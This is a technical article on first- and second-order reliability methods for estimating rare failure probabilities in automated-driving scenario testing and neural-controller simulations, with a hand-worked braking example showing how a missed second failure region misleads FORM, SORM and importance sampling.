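# First- and second-order reliability analysis of automated-vehicle scenarios and neural controllers

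## How a driving scenario becomes a reliability problem

The first-order and second-order reliability methods, FORM and SORM, estimate the probability that an engineered system fails when failure is rare. Structural engineers developed them for questions such as how likely a beam is to meet a load greater than its strength when neither quantity is known exactly. Both methods first search for the most likely combination of inputs that causes failure, then estimate the probability from the shape of the boundary between safe and failing inputs around that point. The mathematics dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) dates its completion to the 1980s.

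Automated driving has a problem of the same kind. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that serious incidents have to be so rare that test driving alone would need millions or billions of miles to demonstrate safety. Developers mostly prefer to test chosen situations, many of them in simulation. A simulation run takes uncertain inputs (how fast, how close, how sudden), much as a structural model takes loads and strengths, and ends safely or unsafely. *Application of structural reliability methods for the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Most, Rasch and colleagues, 2023) applies the structural methods directly to automated driving.

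### Logical scenarios and their distributions

The vocabulary for describing traffic situations comes from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018), which distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario specifies parameters and their ranges, here the lane widths, the curve radius and the positions of the two vehicles along the lane. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, and only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator.

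In that definition, probability distributions over the ranges are optional, as are correlations (lane width varies with curve radius) and conditions (the truck must be ahead of the car). A reliability calculation needs the distributions, because without them simulations can find crashes but can't estimate the probability of a crash. "Logical scenario" here therefore always means parameters with distributions.

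The distributions come from recorded traffic. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) uses 2,916 cut-ins extracted from the HighD recordings of motorway traffic. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane of the vehicle under test. Four parameters describe each cut-in, including the other vehicle's speed and the distance between the two vehicles at the start. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) used kernel density estimation to fit a distribution to such data. This method places a small Gaussian bump on every recorded case and averages the bumps. It doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution or independence between parameters.

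The fitted density is least reliable in the tail. A few thousand recordings are unlikely to contain a one-in-a-million combination, and beyond the last recorded case the density depends mostly on how wide the analyst made the bumps. De Gelder and Op den Camp also tried fitting a generalized Pareto distribution only to the values above a high threshold, which extreme value theory justifies under mild conditions, but this still extrapolates beyond the data. Rare failures tend to lie in the tail, so an error there affects every failure probability, however it is computed.

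### The limit-state function

A simulation run produces a time history of positions and speeds. The reliability methods need a single number from it, and the recipe is to choose a safety measure, take its worst value during the run and subtract a threshold. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, set up a cut-in this way with two inputs, the distance between the vehicles at the moment of the cut-in and the rate at which that distance is changing. Their output is the smallest distance that occurs while the automated vehicle adjusts its speed, and an accident is any run in which it falls below a threshold δ. As a limit-state function this reads

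g(x) = (smallest distance during the run) − δ

where x is the list of scenario parameters. A positive g means a safe run, and zero or less means failure. The same construction works with time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) compares the minimum TTC in a scenario with a threshold η to decide whether the scenario is dangerous, which gives g(x) = (minimum TTC) − η.

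The threshold therefore determines what counts as failure. Failure is contact between the vehicles when δ = 0, and a near miss when η is a second or two. Near misses can be far more common than crashes, so the probability of a near miss should not be used as the probability of a crash.

A graded margin also keeps information that a crash count discards. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) covers 108 cut-in runs of the driving software Autoware Universe, none of which had a collision, so a crash count would give the same result for every run. Graded by normalized minimum TTC, 98 of the runs fell in the most cautious of five classes and two in the least cautious. Graded by the ratio of the minimum gap, only 20 fell in the most cautious class and three in the least. A search for failures can use such differences between runs to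 move toward smaller margins. But the two measures grade the same driving quite differently, so the choice between them will generally change the failure boundary and the probability of failure.

### A probability given the scenario

With f(x) for the joint density of the parameters, the failure probability is the integral of f over the failure set:

p = P(g(X) ≤ 0) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0

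This p is the conditional probability that a cut-in goes wrong once it is under way, and it does not include how often cut-ins happen. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses as separate inputs an exposure for each functional scenario, such as once per hour for a typical vehicle, and a conditional probability for each concrete scenario within it. De Gelder and Op den Camp define exposure as the expected number of encounters per hour of driving and estimate it by counting encounters in the recorded data.

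How often a vehicle fails in a scenario depends on how often the scenario occurs as well as on p, the probability of failure when it does. If p = 10⁻⁶, the vehicle fails about once in a million hours when the scenario occurs once an hour, and about once in a billion hours when it occurs once in a thousand hours. For a whole operating domain, Zhao and colleagues divide the parameter space into logical scenarios, multiply each one's conditional failure probability by its share of real operation, and add the results. This sum omits any situation that no logical scenario describes. FORM and SORM estimate the conditional failure probability for one logical scenario at a time.

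### What brute force costs

Brute-force Monte Carlo draws N parameter sets from f, runs the simulator on each and divides the number of failures by N. The count of failures is binomial, so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/N. Its coefficient of variation d, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is the square root of (1 − p)/(pN). Solving for N gives

N = (1 − p) / (p d²)

For p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10%, that is about 10⁸ runs. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) gives the equivalent rule that a probability of order 10⁻ᵏ needs more than 10ᵏ⁺² samples to bring the variation under 10%. At one second per run, 10⁸ runs take a single processor a little over three years.

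Common events also take many tests to estimate precisely. In a hypothetical example by Zhao and colleagues, 500 road tests produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%, and the coefficient of variation of that estimate is still about 24%.

The formula does not depend on the number of parameters or the shape of g, so brute force works just as well for a discontinuous g with a dozen separate failure regions as for a smooth one. Brute force is therefore the reference for the faster methods, all of which gain their speed by making assumptions about g.

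### The design point, FORM and SORM

Standard normal space is the parameter space after a transformation that makes every input an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) names the Rosenblatt and Nataf transforms as the usual choices. For independent inputs, the transformation is u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), where F is the input's cumulative distribution function and Φ is the standard normal one. In the new coordinates, the probability density depends only on the distance from the origin and is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2).

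Write G(u) for the limit-state function in these coordinates. The design point z is the solution of a constrained minimization:

minimize ‖u‖ subject to G(u) ≤ 0

Since probability density falls with distance from the origin, the nearest failure point is also the most probable one. Its distance from the origin is the reliability index, β = ‖z‖. The usual search repeatedly replaces G by its tangent plane and moves to the point closest to the origin where that plane reaches zero. The ratios zᵢ/β give the direction of z, and their squares add up to one. They indicate how much the failure depends on each input, for example on how late a cut-in is rather than how fast.

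FORM replaces the failure boundary by its tangent plane at z. The derivation in Mathew, Prajith and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction*, is short. The linearized G is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal. Its mean is β times the length of the gradient, its standard deviation is the length of the gradient, and the probability that it falls below zero is therefore

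p ≈ Φ(−β)

A reliability index of 3 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻³, an index of 4 to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and an index of 4.75 to about 10⁻⁶. Small modelling errors in g or in the parameter distributions are enough to lower the index from 4.75 to 4.65, which raises the probability by about 60%.

SORM keeps the design point and corrects for curvature. In the n − 1 directions along the boundary it fits a parabola-shaped surface with principal curvatures kᵢ, and a formula that Breitung derived in 1984 multiplies the FORM estimate by one factor for each:

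p ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ (1 − β kᵢ)^(−1/2), for i = 1, …, n − 1

Here k is positive when the boundary bends towards the origin, so that the failure set partly wraps around the origin and the true probability exceeds the FORM value. Many texts, including one by Mathew and colleagues, use the opposite sign and write (1 + β κ)^(−1/2). With β = 4, a single curvature of k = 0.1 multiplies the FORM estimate by 1.29, and k = −0.1 multiplies it by 0.85. The factors for different directions multiply together, so ten directions with k = 0.1 would multiply the estimate by almost 13.

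As β k approaches 1, the factor goes to infinity, because the boundary is then close to a sphere around the origin and no single point on it is clearly the nearest. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) mentions both these singularities and the loss of accuracy in Breitung's formula at small to moderate β. SORM also needs all second derivatives of G at the design point, which means 55 distinct derivatives for ten inputs. The formulas are also used well outside structural engineering. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) derives the FORM index and the SORM product for Gaussian inputs in power grids from large-deviation theory.

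If the failure set is convex, it lies entirely beyond the tangent plane, so the FORM estimate Φ(−β) is an upper bound on p, as Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2021) note in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*. According to *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours* (2020), the approximation is not conservative for a concave failure region. Traffic dynamics do not guarantee convexity, so a FORM estimate for a driving scenario is not a safe upper bound unless someone has checked that the failure set is convex.

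### Sampling around the design point

FORM and SORM return a number with no error bar. Importance sampling uses the same design point to get an estimate that does have one. The analyst draws N points uⱼ from a density h that favours failure, runs the simulator on each, and weights every failure by the ratio of the true density to the sampling density:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I[G(uⱼ) ≤ 0] · w(uⱼ), with w(u) = φ(u)/h(u)

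Here I is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, and φ is the standard normal density in n dimensions. On average, the weights exactly correct for sampling from h instead of φ, provided h is positive wherever failure can occur. In design-point importance sampling, h is a normal density with unit variances centred on z, so the weight is w(u) = exp(β²/2 − z·u), where z·u is the dot product.

If the boundary is flat, half the draws fail and the variance has a closed form. At β = 4.75, the coefficient of variation reaches 10% after about 540 runs, plus those needed to find z, compared with 10⁸ for brute force. This is the ideal case. The estimator needs more runs as the boundary departs from a plane, but curvature alone does not bias it as it biases FORM.

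### What the methods assume

Brute force needs none of the following conditions, and a driving simulator may break any of them.

The limit-state function g must be continuous and have usable gradients, because a g that takes only the values "crash" and "no crash" gives the search no slope to follow. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* stresses that the search also relies on g decreasing towards the most central failure point, and that downhill methods of this kind may miss the global optimum. Wagner and colleagues also require G(0) > 0, meaning that the run at the origin must be safe. If the inputs are independent, this is the run with every input at its median.

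Using FORM or SORM at a single design point assumes that one failure region dominates. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives an example in which two regions matter equally, G(u) = β²/2 − u₁u₂, where failure occurs if both inputs are large and have the same sign. The two design points lie on opposite sides of the origin, both at distance β. For β = √12, the exact failure probability is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. FORM at one design point gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. SORM gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for each region, and the sum, 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, is within a few per cent of the exact value.

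An analyst who found only one of the two points would get a worse estimate from the better methods. SORM would give half the true probability, and in practice so would importance sampling, because almost no samples centred on one point land in the other region. The computed coefficient of variation would still look acceptable. Most and colleagues warn that different failure modes and regions may occur within each traffic scenario they investigated.

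FORM also requires the boundary to be nearly flat around the design point, and SORM requires that a parabola fit it there. The region where this must hold grows with the dimension. A typical draw in n-dimensional standard normal space lies about √n from the origin, which is 2 in four dimensions and 10 in a hundred. A distance of 10 is about twice that of a design point at 4.75, and in a hundred dimensions the part of the boundary that contributes most to the failure probability spreads far from the point where the plane or parabola was fitted. A cut-in with two or four parameters has few enough dimensions to avoid this problem.

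### A neural controller in the loop

A learned controller fits the same form. In closed loop the network reads the state of the vehicle and its surroundings at each time step and sets steering and acceleration, the simulator advances everything by one step, and the cycle repeats. The uncertain inputs are the initial state s₀ and the disturbances w₀, …, w_{T−1}, such as sensor noise or the next move of another driver. Together they determine the whole trajectory, so the worst margin along it is an ordinary function of them:

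g(s₀, w₀, …, w_{T−1}) = smallest value of m(s_t) over t = 0, …, T

where m(s_t) is the margin at step t, for instance the distance to the nearest vehicle less a threshold. The network's weights sit inside g, as the stiffness of a beam sits inside a structural model.

A design-point search only works if every source of randomness is among the inputs. In De Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations, the same concrete scenario can end in a collision in one run and safely in the next, so each parameter set has a collision probability instead of a definite outcome. The search has no fixed boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios to find until the analyst turns the simulator's hidden random draws into explicit inputs.

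Modeling a random disturbance at every time step can make the list of inputs long. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) uses Monte Carlo to estimate the probability that a driving controller stays safe for 10 seconds as it approaches an intersection, from a grid of starting positions and speeds. The probability is higher farther from the intersection and at lower speeds. The time step is 0.05 seconds, which makes 200 steps, so even one random disturbance per step would give 200 inputs, far beyond moderate dimension. An analyst can instead describe the disturbance with a few numbers, such as when another driver brakes and how hard. This reduces the inputs to a handful but leaves out every disturbance that does not fit the description.

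## A braking scenario worked through by hand

This example uses two inputs and invented numbers to show each step of the method and how the method can fail. An automated car closes on a slower vehicle moving at constant speed. When the car first detects the vehicle, the gap d is normally distributed with mean 47.5 m and standard deviation 5 m. The closing speed v is independent of d and normally distributed with mean 15 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s. The car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s².

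The car uses up 0.5v metres of the gap while it reacts and v²/(2 × 7.5) metres while it brakes. The limit-state function is what remains:

g = d − 0.5v − v²/15

When g is negative, its magnitude is the number of metres by which the gap was too short. In the median run, the car needs 22.5 m of its 47.5 m gap and stops closing with 25 m left.

For normal inputs, the transformation to standard normal space only subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as Mathew and colleagues set out. With u₁ for speed and u₂ for gap, v = 15 + 2u₁ and d = 47.5 + 5u₂. Substituting these and dividing by 5, which leaves the failure boundary where it was, gives

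G(u) = g/5 = 5 + u₂ − u₁ − 0.0533 u₁²

The gradient is ∇G = (−1 − 0.1067 u₁, 1).

### The search, step by step

The standard search is the Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler update. Marelli, Schöbi and Sudret (2023), in *UQ[py]Lab user manual*, the documentation of a reliability package from ETH Zurich, derive it from the conditions for a nearest point:

u_next = [(∇G·u − G(u)) / ‖∇G‖²] ∇G

with G and its gradient taken at the current point u. With two inputs, the tangent plane reaches zero along a straight line, and each update jumps to the point of that line nearest the origin.

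The search starts at the origin, where G = 5 and the gradient is (−1, 1), with squared length 2. The factor in brackets is (0 − 5)/2 = −2.5, so the first update moves to (2.5, −2.5). In physical units, that is a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 35 m. The car needs 36.7 m, so this run fails by 1.7 m. The update overshot the boundary because the linear approximation omits the squared term in G.

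At (2.5, −2.5) the gradient is (−1.267, 1), with squared length 2.604, and G = −0.333. The factor is now (−5.667 + 0.333)/2.604 = −2.048, and multiplying the gradient by it gives (2.594, −2.048). Further updates barely move the point:

| Update | u₁ | u₂ | G | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.500 | −2.500 | −0.333 | 3.536 |
| 2 | 2.594 | −2.048 | −0.0005 | 3.305 |
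| 3 | 2.601 | −2.038 | −0.000003 | 3.304 |
| 4 | 2.602 | −2.037 | −0.00000002 | 3.304 |

Typical stopping rules in the manual by Marelli and colleagues require the reliability index and the point itself to change by at most 10⁻³, and G to fall to at most 10⁻⁶ of its starting value. The search here meets all of these rules after five updates. If the simulator supplies no derivatives, each gradient needs two extra runs, so the whole search takes about 15 runs.

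Full steps work in this example because the boundary is nearly straight. For harder cases, the manual describes an improved version by Zhang and Der Kiureghian, which shortens any step that doesn't sufficiently lower a score combining distance from the origin and the size of G. This version assumes that G is differentiable everywhere.

The end point passes the test for a nearest point, since (2.602, −2.037) is −2.037 times the gradient of G there, (−1.278, 1). The test uses only the value and gradient of G at that point, so it can't rule out a closer failure point elsewhere.

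### The estimates and the exact value

The reliability index is β = 3.304, and FORM gives Φ(−3.304) = 4.76 × 10⁻⁴.

SORM needs the curvature of the boundary at the design point. The only nonzero second derivative of G is ∂²G/∂u₁² = −0.1067. The procedure of Mathew and colleagues takes its component along the boundary and divides by the length of the gradient, which gives −0.025 in their sign convention, or k = +0.025 in the convention used above. The boundary bends towards the origin, so FORM underestimates the failure probability. The correction factor is (1 − 3.304 × 0.025)^(−1/2) = 1.044, and SORM gives 4.97 × 10⁻⁴.

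With only two inputs, the exact failure probability can also be computed. At a given closing speed, the probability that the gap is shorter than the car's stopping distance is Φ(−5 + u₁ + 0.0533u₁²). Averaging this over the distribution of u₁ by numerical integration gives a failure probability of 4.99 × 10⁻⁴. The FORM estimate is about 5% too low, and the SORM estimate is less than 0.5% too low. Brute-force Monte Carlo would need about 200,000 runs to reach a coefficient of variation of 10%.

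Errors of this size are ordinary for FORM on a smooth problem with a single failure region. In *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a FORM program and ran it on a polynomial limit-state function of two correlated normal inputs. After six iterations, the program gave a failure probability of 3.07 × 10⁻³, about 7% above the 2.87 × 10⁻³ from ten million Monte Carlo samples. When they moved the mean values further from failure, it gave 1.83 × 10⁻⁴ after seven iterations, about 6% above the Monte Carlo estimate of 1.73 × 10⁻⁴.

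In physical units, the design point is a closing speed of 20.2 m/s and a gap of 37.3 m. The car covers 10.1 m while it reacts and 27.2 m while it brakes, which together equal the gap. Speed accounts for 62% of the squared distance from the origin and the gap for 38%, so in this scenario an unusually fast approach matters more than an unusually short gap.

### A detector that misses slow approaches

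Now suppose the car relies on a learned detector that misses every vehicle ahead whose closing speed is below 8.4 m/s. The car doesn't brake for a vehicle it hasn't detected, so it hits that vehicle whatever the gap. This speed threshold is 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, so the fault adds a second failure region, u₁ < −3.3, with probability Φ(−3.3) = 4.83 × 10⁻⁴. The two regions barely overlap, so the true failure probability rises to 9.82 × 10⁻⁴.

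The new region has its own local design point at (−3.3, 0), which corresponds to a closing speed of 8.4 m/s and the median gap. This point is 3.300 from the origin, slightly closer than the first one at 3.304. It is therefore, by definition, the design point of the whole problem, and the point the search found is only a local one.

The search still ends at the same point as before. All its updates lie at closing speeds between 15 and 20.2 m/s, where the detector works, so the faulty car and the sound car produce identical output in every run. The slope of G also leads the search away from the fault, because lowering the closing speed makes braking easier and increases the margin until the detector fails. G then drops abruptly, and its slope on the safe side does not indicate the drop. With the median gap, the car has 38.6 m to spare when closing at just over 8.4 m/s but crashes at just under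 8.4 m/s.

Starting the search somewhere else doesn't help much. From (−3, 0), only 0.3 away from the new region, the first update jumps to (2.55, −3.75) and later updates converge on the old design point. A start inside the region would produce a crash, but the update would then divide by zero. A car that never brakes has no stopping distance, so the simulator would have to return some fixed negative value for it, and the gradient would be zero.

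### What 10,000 samples around the first point give

Importance sampling centred on the first design point is a poor check on FORM here. Although the method doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary, its draws would almost certainly miss the new region. In these draws, u₁ has mean 2.602 and would have to fall 5.9 standard deviations below it to reach that region. The probability of that is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per draw, so the chance of at least one hit in 10,000 draws is about one in 56,000.

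So the analyst almost certainly sees only the first region. The estimate is then about 4.99 × 10⁻⁴, roughly half the true value. The coefficient of variation computed from the samples is about 2%, which puts the true value about 50 reported standard errors above the estimate.

The estimator is nevertheless unbiased. By the weight formula above, a hit at (−3.3, 0) would have a weight of about 1.26 million. Most hits would land at shorter gaps and have smaller weights, and the average weight over all possible hits is about 270,000. Multiplying this average by the chance of a hit gives 4.83 × 10⁻⁴, exactly the missing probability. But the estimates would average to the true value only over an enormous number of repeated studies. Nearly all of these studies would report half the true value, and a very few would report values far too high, because a single hit of average weight among 10,000 draws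 adds 27 to the estimated probability.

By the same formulas, the true coefficient of variation for 10,000 draws is about 118,000%, compared with the 2% estimated from the samples. Importance sampling with the wrong centre would need about 1.4 trillion runs to bring it down to 10%, while brute force needs about 100,000.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this in one dimension. Failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the analyst samples only around γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But if the number of samples grows only polynomially, the estimate is close to the probability of the region above γ alone, and with high probability the relative error computed from the samples also grows only polynomially. The theorem also covers k < 1,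 where the missed region is nearer to zero and holds most of the failure probability.

The output of the first run shows no sign of the problem. The search converged, and about half the draws failed, as expected with a nearly flat boundary. FORM, SORM and importance sampling agree to within 5%, but this doesn't confirm the result, because all three start from the same design point and so share the same omission. The same problem can occur in real studies, where there is no exact answer to check against.

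### Adding a second centre

If the analyst knows about (−3.3, 0), the repair is simple. Half the draws come from a normal density centred on the first design point and half from one centred on the second. The sampling density h in the weights is now the average of the two:

h(u) = ½ φ(u − z₁) + ½ φ(u − z₂)

This h applies to every draw, whichever centre produced it. At (−3.3, 0) the second half of h is large, so the weight drops from 1.26 million to 0.0086. No crash in the low-speed region can have a larger weight. With the same 10,000 runs, the estimate is now near 9.82 × 10⁻⁴, with a coefficient of variation of about 2%, the same as in the wrong study.

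*Treatment of Multiple Design Points in Reliability Methods* (1998) already combines the locations of several design points with a quick asymptotic estimate of the probability around each. Here those estimates would be 4.97 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.83 × 10⁻⁴, so splitting the draws equally between the two points is about right.

Finding the second centre is harder. One technique, implemented as *MultiFORM* in the open-source library OpenTURNS, adds a bump to G around each design point already found, so that a restarted search has to look elsewhere. The resulting list of points may be incomplete, according to its documentation. In the braking example, the bump would push the search away from the first point, but the search would still follow the slopes of the braking margin and the bump, neither of which depends on the detector.

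Random exploration can miss regions as well. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* tests subset simulation, which approaches failure through a series of easier thresholds, on a function with four equally important design points. The method found all four in only nine of 50 runs, three in 29, two in 11 and one in the remaining run. Combining several runs would still leave the estimate too low.

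Plain Monte Carlo sampling would have been enough to find this particular fault. Among 10,000 draws from the real distribution, about ten would fail, roughly half of them at low closing speed. The estimated failure probability would be rough, with a coefficient of variation of 32%, but the chance of seeing at least one low-speed crash would be above 99%. Ansys' *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)*, the documentation of a commercial tool, describes a modest form of this check, in which the program picks starting points for separate searches from an initial Monte Carlo sample. About 6,200 such draws would catch the detector fault with 95% probability.

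Doubling both standard deviations for the exploratory draws would cut that to about 60, because one draw in 20 would then have a closing speed below 8.4 m/s. This works because the fault lies far from the mean and extends outwards without limit. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, do not assume that a wider input distribution makes failure more likely, and an analyst who doesn't yet know where the failures are cannot confirm that it does. Drawing from the real distribution avoids this assumption, but it would take about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure in a missed region with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

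## What the simulator must supply: margins and gradients

The search in the braking example used the remaining gap in metres. If the simulator instead returned only 1 for a safe run and −1 for a crash, a small change to the median run would leave the output at 1. The gradient would be zero, and the search would stop before its first step. The slope between two runs on opposite sides of the boundary would be nonzero, but its size would depend only on how far apart the analyst placed them.

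Optimizers often replace the step from safe to failed with a steep S-shaped curve. *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (Tong, Subramanyam and Rao, 2020) gives one such formula, which applies the curve to the difference between a graded output and its limit. Smoothing therefore doesn't help when the simulator has no graded output.

For simulators that return only pass or fail, *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* proposes a method that uses no gradients. It divides the input space into simplices (triangles, if there are two inputs) whose corners are completed runs. A simplex counts as safe if all its corners are safe and as failed if all have failed. The method places each new run where the result should classify the most probability as safe or failed. It works best with eight or fewer inputs and can miss a small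 failure region enclosed by safe corners.

### Building a margin

Many limit-state functions g describe the same failure set. They have the same failure probability and design point, because both depend only on where g is zero or negative. But a search may find the design point with one of these functions and fail to find it with another.

The smallest distance between the vehicles does not work as the margin in the braking example if the simulator stops at contact, because it would then be zero for every crash. The first update moves to a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 35 m, where the formula gives g = −1.7 m. The simulator would instead return g = 0 with a zero gradient, and the second update would divide zero by zero. A program that accepted the point because g = 0 would report a reliability index of 3.54 and a failure probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the exact value.

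Impact speed distinguishes one crash from another. In the run above, the car has 25 m left after its reaction time, brakes from 20 m/s and hits the other vehicle at 5 m/s. Here the impact speed w equals √(−15g), so its slope with respect to g becomes infinite at the boundary. With −w as the margin for crashes, the next update overshoots the boundary, going from G = −0.333 to G = +0.333. Using −w²/15 instead avoids this because it equals g. Squared impact speed divided by twice the deceleration is the extra distance the car needed to stop, so its negative extends the gap smoothly past contact.

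Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, combine impact speed with the brake threat number (BTN). The BTN is the share of its available braking that a car needs to avoid a collision, so above 1 braking alone is not enough. Their limit-state function is

g = (1 + τ) − (min(BTN, 1) + Δv)

where Δv is the impact speed, zero if there is no collision, and τ is the impact speed that counts as failure. The BTN grades the runs without a collision. The cap at 1 means that after contact only the impact speed changes g. Gyllenhammar and colleagues set τ to about 26.2 m/s, at which their injury model gives a 40% probability of critical or worse injury. They use subset simulation, which only ranks runs by g, so a steep slope at contact does no harm. It could still disturb a design-point search.

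Evidence on how much the choice of margin matters comes mostly from subset simulation. In *On Automated Vehicle Collision Risk Estimation using Threat Metrics in Subset Simulation*, Åsljung, Zandén and colleagues (2021) tested several measures on adaptive cruise control in cut-ins. All came relatively close to a Monte Carlo reference, and those based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable did a little better. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a thesis that includes this study, Åsljung (2022) makes the stronger claim that the measures differed significantly. In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016) extrapolated from near-collisions to collisions, and also found an unavoidable-collision measure more robust than one based on the collision itself. These results all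 favour margins that reflect what the car can still do to avoid a collision, though none comes from a gradient search.

Time-to-collision (TTC) also has a steep slope near contact. While the car in the braking example brakes, its gap is r + w²/15, where w is now the current closing speed and r is the gap left at the end. Its TTC is r/w + w/15, which has a minimum of 2√(r/15) during braking. A car that ends 3.75 m away has a minimum TTC of 1 s, and one that ends 15 cm away has a minimum of 0.2 s. A threshold of 1 s, which *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses as one of its pass/fail criteria, keeps the search away from the steep part, but it also changes the event whose probability is estimated. By SORM, the probability of a minimum TTC below 1 s is about 2.4 × 10⁻³, nearly five times the probability of a crash.

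### Where margins jump or go flat

Some measures are undefined for most runs. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* evaluates TTC and the BTN only while the vehicle in front is within one car width sideways. If a car 20 m ahead, closing at 10 m/s, drifts towards the lane but turns back just before coming within that width, the run has no TTC. If it drifts a centimetre further, the minimum TTC is 2 s or less. Gyllenhammar and colleagues found that only about 6% of their random cut-ins gave a meaningful BTN, so they had to draw 20,000 runs at the first level to get enough useful starting points. A design-point search that starts at the median would probably have no gradient to follow. They suggest adding a term for how close a run comes to having a BTN, but warn that merged measures can pull the search in conflicting directions.

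Emergency braking makes the margin jump because the system either triggers or doesn't. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes two published triggers. One activates the brakes when no steering, braking or accelerating manoeuvre can avoid the object, and the other when every physically possible trajectory ends in a collision.

A simpler trigger shows the effect on g. Suppose a car brakes gently at 3 m/s² and switches to 7.5 m/s² when TTC drops below 1.2 s. If gentle braking alone would leave a gap of 2.17 m, TTC stays above 1.2 s and the final gap is 2.17 m. If it would leave 2.15 m, the emergency brake triggers at a gap of 4.6 m and the final gap is about 3.6 m. The slightly more dangerous approach therefore ends with a gap about 1.5 m larger. If the analyst counts anything under 3 m as a near miss, the first run fails and the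 second passes, so the failure set contains a narrow band with safe runs on both sides.

Taking the worst value over time can add kinks to g. If the moment of the smallest gap shifts gradually as the inputs change, the gradient of g stays continuous. But when another driver brakes twice, the gap has two low points, and a small change in the inputs can make the second one lower. At that point g stays continuous but its gradient jumps. Tong and colleagues assume a function with continuous second derivatives and a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary. Where failure depends on a minimum of several functions, they recommend a smooth approximation.

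Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use the standard approximation, the soft minimum:

softmin(m₁, …, m_T) = −(1/b) log Σ exp(−b m_t)

The smooth approximation lies below the true minimum by up to log(T)/b, where T is the number of time steps. In one of their problems, robots search an area for 100 s in steps of 0.1 s, with b = 100 and distances in metres. The error from smoothing over time can then reach 7 cm, while the robots' detection range is only 25 or 50 cm. In the braking example, a 7 cm error would raise the failure probability by about 3%. A larger b reduces the error but makes the kink sharper again.

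Discrete parameters make g a step function along their axes. If one vehicle in five is a truck, "truck" becomes u > 0.84 in standard normal space, and g is constant along that axis except for one jump. An analyst can run a separate search for each combination of discrete values and add the results, weighted by the probability of each combination. Three parameters with four values each require 64 searches. Adaptive importance sampling does not need gradients, and Ansys' *Safety Assessment of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) illustrates its use with discrete variables in a case study of a car approaching the end of a motorway traffic jam.

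Dawson and Fan model a power line outage as a continuous change. They multiply the line's usual admittance, which measures how easily current flows, by an S-shaped function of a normally distributed variable, so the line can be partly out of service. A gradient search can then move from a working line to a failed one, but the most likely failure it finds may include a partly failed line that no real grid would have.

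### Gradients from repeated runs

Any simulator can supply gradients by finite differences. The analyst runs the scenario once at the current point and once more for each input, with only that input slightly changed. With 12 inputs, each gradient takes 13 runs, so a search with ten updates takes 130. SORM also needs second derivatives, which can be obtained by fitting a quadratic function. With 12 inputs, a full quadratic has one constant, 12 slopes and 78 second-order coefficients, so the fit takes at least 91 runs. Both figures are far below the 10⁸ runs of brute force. With 200 inputs, a gradient takes 201 runs and the quadratic fit at least 20,301.

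The size of the change is harder to choose. A large step averages over the bend in g, while a small one amplifies any numerical noise in the simulator's output. If the noise is at most ε and the second derivative about M, the error of a one-sided difference with step h is at most

hM/2 + 2ε/h

This error bound is smallest at a step of h = 2√(ε/M). In the braking example, suppose the simulator's final gap is accurate to 1 cm, which is 0.002 in units of G. For closing speed, M is 0.107, so the best step is 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.5 m/s. The slope is then accurate to about 2%. With a step of 0.001 standard deviations, noise alone could produce an error of 4, three times the true slope at the design point.

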